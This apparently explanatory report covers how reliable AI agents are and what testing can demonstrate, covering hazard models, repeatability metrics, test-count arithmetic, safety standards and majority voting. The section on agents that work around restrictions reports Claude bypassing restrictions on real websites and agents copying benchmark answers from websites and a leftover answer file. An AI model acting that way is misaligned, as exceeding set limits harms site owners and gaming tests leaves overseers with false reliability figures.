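If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates for agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. The table compares the two models for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
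| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% |

A falling hazard improves the outlook for very long tasks but worsens it for anyone who needs 99% reliability. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but in the case Ord describes, it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does. He concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

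### When in a task agents fail

Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of an agent's tasks of each length are hard and half are easy, with constant hazards of 1 and 0.1 failures per hour. The agent succeeds on 64% of the one-hour tasks and 18% of the ten-hour tasks, which look like rates of 0.45 and 0.17 failures per hour. The hazard seems to fall by more than half, though it never changes within a task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

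Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if METR's slope β is at most 1, the same curve could come from tasks whose hazards are all constant or from tasks whose hazards are all rising. Zhao estimates that β is at most 1 for 19 of 20 models in METR's newer data.

Repeated runs can help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, an agent should succeed in both of two runs at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in one run at a similar two-hour task, because the total hazard is the same. If two successes at one hour are more common, the hazard must be rising within tasks. Zhao applied a version of this test to the same data, and the main analysis pointed to a rising hazard for nine of ten frontier models. When only the tasks on which METR had timed people were included, the result was no longer statistically clear for any of the ten.

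The test assumes that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same kind. Zhao checked this by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 chains of calculations at two lengths, with eight runs of each chain at each length. Each step multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. The model got the first 24 steps all right in 87% of runs when the chain ended there, but in only 72% when it continued to step 48. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, extending the chain from 48 to 96 steps cut the success rate on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points.

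The longer lists of numbers caused the largest part of the drop on both models, though on Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct 24th result, returned the error rate to that of a short chain. These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may be quite different for agents. Still, a step's failure rate in a short test may not hold inside a long task. Splitting a long task may help if something can check the intermediate result.

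### Repeatability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton carried out the broadest comparison of agents with engineering's ideas of reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They also used 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 that contained errors. Agents attempted each task five times.

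The study uses twelve metrics in four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1. The table gives the range of the 15 agents' combined scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online leaderboard.

| Dimension | Metrics | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar cost | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Robustness | Accuracy despite tool faults, changed data formats, rephrased instructions | 0.84 to 0.99 |
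| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | 0.77 to 1.00 |

Consistency is closest to what engineers expect of flight software, which should do the same thing every time in the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every model that supported it, but the results still varied. Server load and scheduling affect how the hardware rounds sums, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks and therefore how the rest of the run goes.

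For a task with measured success rate *p*, the study defines outcome consistency as

(2p − 1)²

and averages it over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. GPT-5's results near its time horizon would score about 0.67 if it succeeded on half its runs of the mixed tasks. An early version of the study used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result, and the final version corrects it.

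An agent can score high on outcome consistency by failing regularly. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard succeeds on only 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80, close to the 0.85 of the most accurate agent, which succeeds on 80.0%. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

Agents were better at repeating the same types of action than at repeating them in the same order. This makes audits harder even when the result is right, because the agent may not follow the approved sequence of steps next time. Variation also makes repairs harder to confirm. If an agent fails on one run in five and its owner changes the instructions, a successful run afterward is weak evidence that the change worked, because the agent already had an 80% chance of succeeding.

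### Rephrased instructions

Engineers test a sensor at the extremes of heat and vibration and can usually expect it to work in between. Wording has no scale with extremes to test. Rabanser and colleagues give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as an example of two requests with the same meaning, and an agent that handles the first may fail on the second.

GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Prompt robustness is the accuracy on these versions divided by the accuracy on the original, capped at 1. Leaderboard scores range from 0.76 to 0.96. An agent with 75% accuracy and a score of 0.84 would succeed on 63% of the rephrased tasks.

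The team also gave each tool call a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error. Most agents lost little or no accuracy, so they coped better with tool faults than with casual writing. An agent can easily notice a missing reply and try again, but it gets no signal when it misreads an instruction.

Rephrasing did less damage on τ-bench than on GAIA. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so it often takes the same action even if it slightly misreads the request. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and each later step diverges further. Some of the losses may also come from the test, since a paraphrase that dropped a detail would count against the agent. The team's automatic filter removed formatting errors and very short paraphrases, but it wouldn't catch a missing detail.

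An agent may fail more often in a public-facing service than in tests with carefully written prompts. The service's owner can get a better estimate of the failure rate by testing with customers' actual messages.

### Changes to the system

An airline can apply ten years of failure data to a part because the part has stayed the same. Pan and colleagues argue that the evidence for an AI system's reliability expires when its model, tools or reference documents change. They would treat each update as a repair, document it and retest whatever it affects. If a system learns from its own experience, they would count each lasting change as a new version.

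An update can raise a model's average success rate and still cause new failures. Suppose an old model fails on 100 of 1,000 types of request and a new one fails on 50, but 25 of those are types the old model handled well. Customers who make those 25 types of request will find that a working service has broken. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors, but on the GAIA benchmark they were no more reliable.

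Frequent changes also limit how much evidence an owner can collect. If an agent does 1,000 tasks a day and its owner changes the instructions every month, no version does more than about 30,000 tasks. Automatic tests before each update can catch large drops in reliability, but not rare failures.

Sometimes an agent fails because its surroundings change while it stays the same. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each part seems to have worked, so an engineer checking them one at a time might find no fault.

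### Agents that work around restrictions

An agent chooses actions that help complete its task, so it may treat a restriction as an obstacle and try another route, which a stuck valve doesn't do. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

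The Princeton team found a milder form of the same behavior in its own study. Many GAIA questions require web access, and the agent often went straight to a website that hosted the benchmark's answers. The harness had also left an answer file in a folder the agent could open. The team blocked access to both for the final version. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for similar shortcuts.

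Shortcuts make measured failure rates too low, because a copied answer counts as a success. They also make calculations about guards less reliable, because the owner may not know how many ways around a guard the agent will try. If a guard blocks 999 of the 1,000 ways to carry out a forbidden action, a random fault that triggers one of these ways gets through one time in 1,000. An agent that tries 100 different ways in a run gets through in one run out of ten.

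Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access like an untrusted program's. The limits should be permissions and independent checks that the agent can't waive. An instruction not to do something is weaker, because following it depends on the same model whose behavior is in doubt.

### Keeping safety out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues score safety in two parts. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, such as verifying a customer's identity. For the tasks with a violation, GPT-4o rates the worst one, and the severity counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is

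1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety is a separate hard constraint because including it in the average could hide rare catastrophes. For example, if an agent scores 0.85 on each of the three dimensions and causes a catastrophe in one task out of 100, its safety score is 0.99, and including that would raise the overall score from 0.85 to 0.885.

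The safety score is also an average, so it has the same weakness. Over 100 tasks, an agent with one catastrophe gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent with four minor violations. An owner who wants to prevent catastrophes has to count them separately.

### Accuracy and reliability over two years

The study's main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

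There were two clear exceptions. Recent models broke rules much less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, also improved, most of all in Claude models. Discrimination, giving higher confidence to tasks the agent will complete correctly, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but the owner can't use its confidence to decide which results to check.

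The gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how the scores are calculated. Accuracy on the leaderboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but several reliability metrics leave little room for improvement or are easy to score highly on. Most robustness scores are close to 1, and an agent that always reported 50% confidence would get a combined predictability score of 0.75, which is higher than nine of the 15 agents' scores. The six most accurate agents also have the six highest reliability scores, so accuracy and reliability are more closely related than the main finding suggests.

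The paper lists further limits. The study used two benchmarks with one harness for each, relied on a language model to judge safety, and required subjective choices about metrics. Running agents at a temperature of 0 may also make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The study doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and it predates the strongest models of late 2026.

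Rabanser and colleagues propose adopting engineering's dimensions of reliability first and its numerical definition later. The numerical definition requires a clear idea of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. They argue that agents currently lack all three, and that software engineers also counted defects before they had formal models. This argument is good for general-purpose agents but weaker for an agent that fills in one kind of form, because its owner can specify all three.

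### Whether better models make reliability scores unnecessary

A perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report 100% confidence every time. One could therefore argue that separate reliability measures are redundant and that developers should just improve accuracy.

The paper responds that this is true only at the limit, and that agents are far from it. Two agents with 90% accuracy can fail in different ways. One may always fail on the same tenth of its tasks, so its owner can find those tasks and give them to a person. The other may fail on a random tenth, so its owner has to check everything.

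In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate how accurate an agent would have to be before such differences stopped mattering. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they put it at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. If METR's trend continues, agents could reach 99.9% on one-hour tasks around the end of 2028.

For outcome consistency, the study's own formula partly supports the objection. An agent with 90% accuracy can score from 0.64 to 1, depending on how its failures are spread across tasks. At 99% accuracy the lowest possible score is 0.96, so the metric adds little information beyond accuracy. Severity is different because accuracy doesn't limit the harm a single failure can do. An agent that succeeds on 99.9% of its tasks may still delete a database while failing at one of the rest.

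## How much testing each target demands

An agent that deletes a database once in 100,000 tasks has a 99% chance of completing a 1,000-task test without deleting one. To show that a failure is rare enough, an owner needs a test so long that an agent that fails too often would almost certainly not pass it.

### Counting failure-free tasks

If an agent fails each task independently with probability *p*, it gets through *n* tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. A failure-free test supports a limit of *p* at 95% confidence if an agent exactly at that limit would pass only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

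n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For 99% confidence, the number is about 4.6/*p*.

| Failure probability to show | Tasks, with no failures | Tasks, with one failure | Time for the failure-free test at 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 29 | 46 | 42 minutes |
| 10⁻² | 299 | 473 | 7 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,700 | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 47,000 | 30 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 470,000 | 10 months |
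| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.7 million | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million | 82 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 470 million | 820 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 8,200 years |

Allowing one failure raises the required number of tasks by 58%, to about 4.7/*p*, and allowing two raises it to 6.3/*p*. The owner has to decide before starting how many failures to allow. If an owner plans a failure-free test for a limit of 10⁻³, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,700 tasks, an agent exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

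Repairing the agent after a failure resets the count to zero. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in that period and has all ten defects fixed. Neither program has a known defect at the end, but the second will probably fail again in the next 10,000 hours.

An agent also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure probability is 10⁻⁴, it passes the failure-free test for a 10⁻³ target only 74% of the time. It passes a test that allows one failure 92% of the time.

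### Testing for ultrareliability

Butler and Finelli applied this kind of calculation to a flight computer with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. The table gives the average wait for a first failure.

| Copies on test | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
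| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

To reach 95% confidence, a test with no failures would have to run three times as long, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that such computers are usually too expensive to test more than ten at once.

Butler and Finelli also looked at reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from the failures found and fixed so far. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its first bugs. They extended the trend and estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight computer's target. Finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

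Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that testers can run quickly. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, the average testing time before a failure is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 32 years for one that receives an input an hour, and 16 days for one that receives an input a month. They doubt that many real systems qualify, because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one.

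An agent that gets one task an hour receives inputs slowly enough, but it may need six minutes for each. Testing would then take 114,000 years instead of 32. The owner could cut that to six weeks by running a million copies at once.

### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it with evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system survives another *t* hours after *t₀* hours without failure is

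t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require either observing a billion first or starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini asked what could justify such a belief.

A developer's record on earlier products is one possible source of evidence for reliability. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* earlier products, an observer with no other information should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is about 95% after 20 successes, and reaching 99.9% takes 998 successes. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

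Mathematical proof is limited in a different way, because it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Daniels and Tudor argue that automated proof has improved greatly since 1993 but still needs a precise specification. Nobody has a precise specification for a task like "handle this customer's complaint fairly".

Engineers can build confidence in a bridge or an engine by making small improvements to a trusted design, but a software fix may introduce a new fault. In some large systems, fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini expected it to support only slightly stronger claims.

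Later writers credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand on the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate for software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having set one, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. British nuclear guidance did have such a rule in the early 1990s, under which engineers could never assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software.

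### Annex D and software "proven in use"

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 applies the arithmetic of failure-free tests to existing software. The table gives the annex's counts for 95% confidence, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce. These counts correspond to the strict end of each SIL band. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives counts for the lenient end, which are one-tenth as large.

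| Level | Failure-free demands, Annex D | Failure-free demands, lenient end | Failure-free hours, Annex D | Failure-free hours, lenient end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 30 | 3 million | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 300 | 30 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 300 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 30,000 | 3 billion | 300 million |

Safety assessors told Ladkin that many developers want to "just put in the numbers" from a product's history and claim a SIL. In a typical case, a client has logs of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use the system at SIL 3. That is enough hours for the lenient end of the SIL 3 band, but Ladkin and Littlewood explain why the claim usually fails.

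A program's good record predicts its future reliability only if the future inputs have exactly the same distribution as the past ones. Some programs, for example, have a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode they stop doing their normal job. If that combination never occurred in the old application but occurs even occasionally in the new one, the record is not a reliable guide. An operating system's input also includes everything it receives between starting up and shutting down, with its order and timing, and such a sequence hardly ever repeats.

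The records must also include every failure, and nothing outside the recorded inputs may affect the result. In one assessment, the developer said the software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

Ladkin and Littlewood also require software that is deterministic and keeps nothing from one run that could affect the next. An agent isn't deterministic, but if it starts every task afresh with the same model and instructions, each task drawn from the same mix is still a trial with a constant probability of failure. An agent that saves notes between tasks breaks the second requirement.

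### A million agents in parallel

Agents are far easier to copy than flight computers. A million agents working without pause would log three billion hours in 125 days, enough to support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour if none of them failed. Checking the results is harder. If each task took six minutes, the agents would complete 30 billion tasks. At five minutes per task, checking them all would take people 1.25 million working years.

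Checking the answers takes most of the testing time, even for small programs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests of a control algorithm that ran at 320 cases a second on each processor core. Without the checking program, a core could run about a million a second. At 320 a second, one core needs four hours to run the 4.6 million tests required to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence. But Ashmore had a formal specification that gave the right answer for every input, and few agents do work that has one.

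An owner can't rely on error messages to find an agent's failures. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that when agents broke an airline's policy, no tool returned an error and the logs didn't show which runs had gone wrong. If a checker catches only half of failures, the owner needs twice as many clean tasks, about 6/*p*. If it never catches a certain kind of failure, running more tasks won't reveal how often that kind occurs.

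Running many copies for a short time can also miss failures that would appear if one copy ran for a long time. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles February 29. If it starts on March 1, 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails on February 29, 2020. A million agents that started on March 1 would finish their combined three billion hours in early July, and none of them would have run on a February 29.

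### Errors in the answer key

Benchmarks store the correct result for each task so that people don't have to check agents' work, but some of those stored results are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Cuadron and colleagues that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. If every error made a correct result count as a failure, a perfect agent would score only 52%. When Rabanser's team removed the faulty tasks, accuracy rose for all agents. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, because they were no longer marked wrong when they were confident and right.

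An answer key can't measure a failure rate lower than the share of correct results it wrongly rejects. If it rejects 1% of correct results, a perfect agent appears to fail on 1% of tasks, and an agent that fails on 0.1% appears to fail on about 1.1%. Measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ requires either a key that wrongly rejects far fewer than one correct result in 10,000 or people to review every result the key rejects.

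The corrected benchmark is also very small, with 26 tasks. Each agent attempts every task five times, but an agent that can do a task once will often do it again, so even 130 successes in 130 runs would be weak evidence about new tasks. If each task is counted once, 26 successes would show only that the failure probability is below about 11%, at 95% confidence.

### The wrong mix of tasks

A test that grades every answer correctly can still give the wrong failure rate if its mix of cases differs from the mix in actual use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With Germany's actual ratio of cats to dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

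With rare failures, the difference can be much greater. An agent might handle ordinary refunds perfectly but get 2% of foreign-currency refunds wrong. If one test task in 1,000 involves foreign currency, its failure rate on the test is 2 × 10⁻⁵. A test of 3,000 tasks would contain about three such refunds, and the agent would probably get all of them right. If one in 20 of a customer's refunds involves foreign currency, the agent's failure rate there is 10⁻³, 50 times as high.

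Wiesbrock proposes building a statistical model of the conditions in which a system will operate. Tests are then drawn from the model at random, and the number needed is calculated in advance. His main example is automatic train operation, where engineers can list weather, track features and signals. A general-purpose agent's requests are harder to list, so its owner may have to sample test tasks from real requests.

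### When the agent changes

The million agents would also need to keep the same model, instructions and tools for 125 days. Daniels and Tudor would restart the test after any change unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier results.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a way to keep some test evidence after an agent changes. Each piece of evidence is recorded with the configuration it came from, the components it depends on and an expiry date, and a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on what changed. For example, if a separate program rejects refunds above a limit whatever the model writes, the tests of that program remain valid when the model is replaced, but the measurements of how often the agent chooses the wrong refund do not. Srivastava states that nobody has yet validated the proposal in practice.

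### Combining tests with prior confidence

Engineers often have some reason to trust a system before they test it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines how far such trust can support a claim. It starts from an informal argument in which an engineer is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁵, but claims only 10⁻³ and treats that weaker claim as certain. The paper formalizes this kind of reasoning and finds that it can require a far more cautious claim.

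Let *y* be the claimed limit and *x* the engineer's doubt that the system meets it. In the worst case, the system fails with probability *y* if the claim is true and fails every time if it is false. The overall probability of failure is then

x + y − xy

With 1% doubt, the engineer could safely claim only about 10⁻², not 10⁻³, because the doubt affects the result far more than the limit does.

Failure-free tests quickly make a high failure rate less plausible, because a system that fails often would be unlikely to pass them all. Conservative Bayesian inference builds on this reasoning. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, the method considers every prior belief that fits the available evidence, updates each with the test results, and reports the worst outcome.

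Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that an agent's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴. Before any tests, the worst-case probability of failure on the next task is 10%. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, it is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. If the engineer starts only 50% confident, it is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ after the same tests. The improvement over the usual 10⁻³ comes from the engineer's initial confidence, so that confidence needs a basis. Good results from an earlier model may not provide one, since an update can introduce new failures.

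Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor shows how hard it can be to agree on that confidence. Its software-based protection system was supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so the regulators accepted one in 1,000 after a review showed that the plant could rely more on a simpler hardware system. Later tests supported the weaker figure.

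### Looking for rare failures

Testers can also run fewer tests if they concentrate on cases that are likely to fail. In importance sampling, testers choose these cases more often than they occur in real use, then give their results less weight to compensate. Each weight is the case's frequency in real use divided by its frequency in the test.

For the refund agent, a tester could use 500 foreign refunds and 500 ordinary ones. Foreign refunds make up 0.1% of the real work and 50% of the test, so each has a weight of 0.002. If the agent fails on ten of them and on no ordinary refunds, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. Measuring that rate on tasks sampled at their real frequencies would take hundreds of thousands of tasks. But 500 successes on ordinary refunds show only that the agent fails on fewer than about 0.6% of them, so the low estimate is right only if the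 tester has correctly identified which kinds of refund cause the failures.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a program to find the inputs that cause failures. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. Failures clustered on a few values. In a problem about colored balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The program learned to pick such values more often. In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many model runs to estimate the failure rate with the same precision.

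Despite the title, Kim and colleagues mostly measured failure rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, or three to four nines of reliability. They left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure. The method also needs an exact answer for every version of a problem and a list of everything that can vary, so it suits forms and calculations better than open-ended work.

Other researchers look for rare outputs to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of harmful requests, importance sampling with 1,000 outputs gave estimates close to those from 10,000 outputs sampled normally. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift their sampling toward unfinished outputs that seem likely to end in a failure. They identify these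 outputs from the model's internal activity, which customers of a hosted model usually can't see. An owner who knew the failure probability for each prompt would still need to know how often users send each one.

### Evidence from real use

Monitoring an agent at work avoids the problem of choosing a realistic mix of tasks, but it is slow, and real people suffer the consequences of the agent's failures. The Bell telephone company's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, but the evidence came from many switches in service, and they had a major outage in January 1990.

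An owner can limit the harm from an agent's failures by expanding its use in stages. If an agent has completed 3,000 tasks without a failure and there is no other evidence of its reliability, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it an even chance of failing at least once in the next 3,000. People might therefore approve its actions for the first 3,000 tasks, then let it act alone only where a mistake is easy to reverse.

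Three papers from 2026 propose ways to make such evidence more systematic. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* calls for repeated runs and minimum scores that the company sets before testing. It keeps the measures separate, so a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another. *More Agents, More Reliable?* recommends stating reliability as a range for a specified mix of tasks and recalculating it whenever the model, the prompt or the mix changes. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* treats each response as an independent trial and projects the number of failures in prolonged use. All three use the arithmetic of ordinary reliability testing, so none lowers the number of tasks needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate.

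### What an owner can demonstrate today

The table assumes failure-free tests at 95% confidence, a person who needs five minutes to grade each task, and an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day.

| Failure probability per task | Grading by people | What else the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 25 hours | Tasks that match real use |
| 10⁻³ | 250 hours | The same, and three days without changes to the agent |
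| 10⁻⁴ | 2,500 hours | A month without changes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 25,000 hours | Ten months without changes, or a realistic simulation |
| 10⁻⁶ | 250,000 hours | Eight years without changes, or a realistic simulation |

When people have to judge the work, 10⁻³ is the lowest failure rate that testing can realistically demonstrate today, and demonstrating 10⁻⁴ is possible but expensive. Under Annex D, the numbers of failure-free demands needed for these two targets would correspond to SIL 2 and SIL 3, though the agent would still not meet the standard's other requirements.

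An owner can test against a stricter target when the failure is narrow, such as deleting a backup, and software can recognize it in the log of tool calls. No person has to grade those tasks, so a company whose agent does 10,000 a day could gather enough evidence for a target of 10⁻⁵ in a month. A model provider could gather enough for 10⁻⁶ by pooling the records of many customers, but only if the customers' agents had similar instructions, tools and work. Testing can't currently provide enough evidence that a general-purpose agent meets a target of 10⁻⁷, let alone aviation's 10⁻⁹.

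Many agents would fail much easier tests. An agent with a 5% failure rate, as estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra on one-hour tasks, would have about two chances in ten million of completing the 299 tasks needed for the 10⁻² target without a failure.

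## Redundancy and voting

Engineers can build a very reliable system from parts that each fail fairly often. They install several copies of a part, have the copies vote, and isolate them so that one fault can't affect them all. If two of three flight computers give the same command and the third differs, the aircraft follows the two that agree. Developers can do the same with language models by running the same step on several models and taking the most common answer.

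### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose an odd number of voters, *n*, each give a wrong answer with probability *p*. The majority is wrong with probability

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*.

With five voters and a 5% error rate, the probability of exactly three wrong votes is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.00113. Four or five wrong votes add 0.00003. The total is about 1,158 errors per million, 43 times fewer than a single voter makes. With 13 voters, the total falls to 1.0 per million.

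The formula holds only if the voters err independently. Voting also helps only if each voter is right more often than wrong. If each is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote among five is wrong 68% of the time.

### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel and colleagues based the Six Sigma Agent on this arithmetic. A planner splits a job into small actions, and five cheap models attempt each one. The system groups answers with similar meanings, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as votes for the same answer. A language model then picks the best answer from the largest group. If the vote is too divided, the system adds four voters at a time, up to a total of 13.

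The team reports that this lowers the defect rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, from 50,000 DPMO to 3.4, the Six Sigma target. The tasks were processing financial documents, routing customer-support requests and analyzing contracts. In one case, the system checked a $47,832.15 invoice in eight actions and found an overcharge of $234.18.

The 3.4 DPMO figure was calculated rather than measured. According to an appendix, the DPMO figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", and the paper doesn't give the number of tasks or actions tested. Demonstrating 3.4 DPMO at 95% confidence would take about 880,000 actions without an error.

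The calculation is also wrong. For 13 voters with a 5% error rate, the formula gives 1.0 DPMO, but the system uses 13 voters only when a vote is divided. Under its published rule, it accepts any answer with at least 60% of the votes, so three wrong votes out of five are enough. If wrong answers agree, as the formula assumes, the error rate would stay near the 1,158 DPMO of an ordinary five-way vote. Elsewhere the paper describes adding voters after a 3–2 split, but the system would still accept wrong 4–1 and 5–0 votes about 30 times per million actions.

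### A million moves without an error

Cognizant's AI lab gave a much stronger demonstration of voting with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, MAKER, that made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) cites research in which the leading reasoning models of the time, working alone, failed beyond about eight disks.

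Each agent in MAKER makes a single move. It receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position. More agents attempt the same move until one answer leads every other by three votes. MAKER discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because they often come from a model whose reasoning has gone wrong.

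If the right answer gets each vote with probability *p* and has only one rival, it is the first to lead by *k* votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table applies this formula to all 1,048,575 moves.

| Required lead | Chance of a perfect run with 0.1% error per vote | Chance of a perfect run with 1% error per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 2 | 35% | Almost zero |
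| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | Over 99.99% | 98.9% |

GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was about one in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough. That takes at least three model calls per move, or more than three million in all. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of moves. If each agent made several moves at once, the number of calls would grow exponentially with the number of moves per agent, because agents would rarely produce the same correct sequence.

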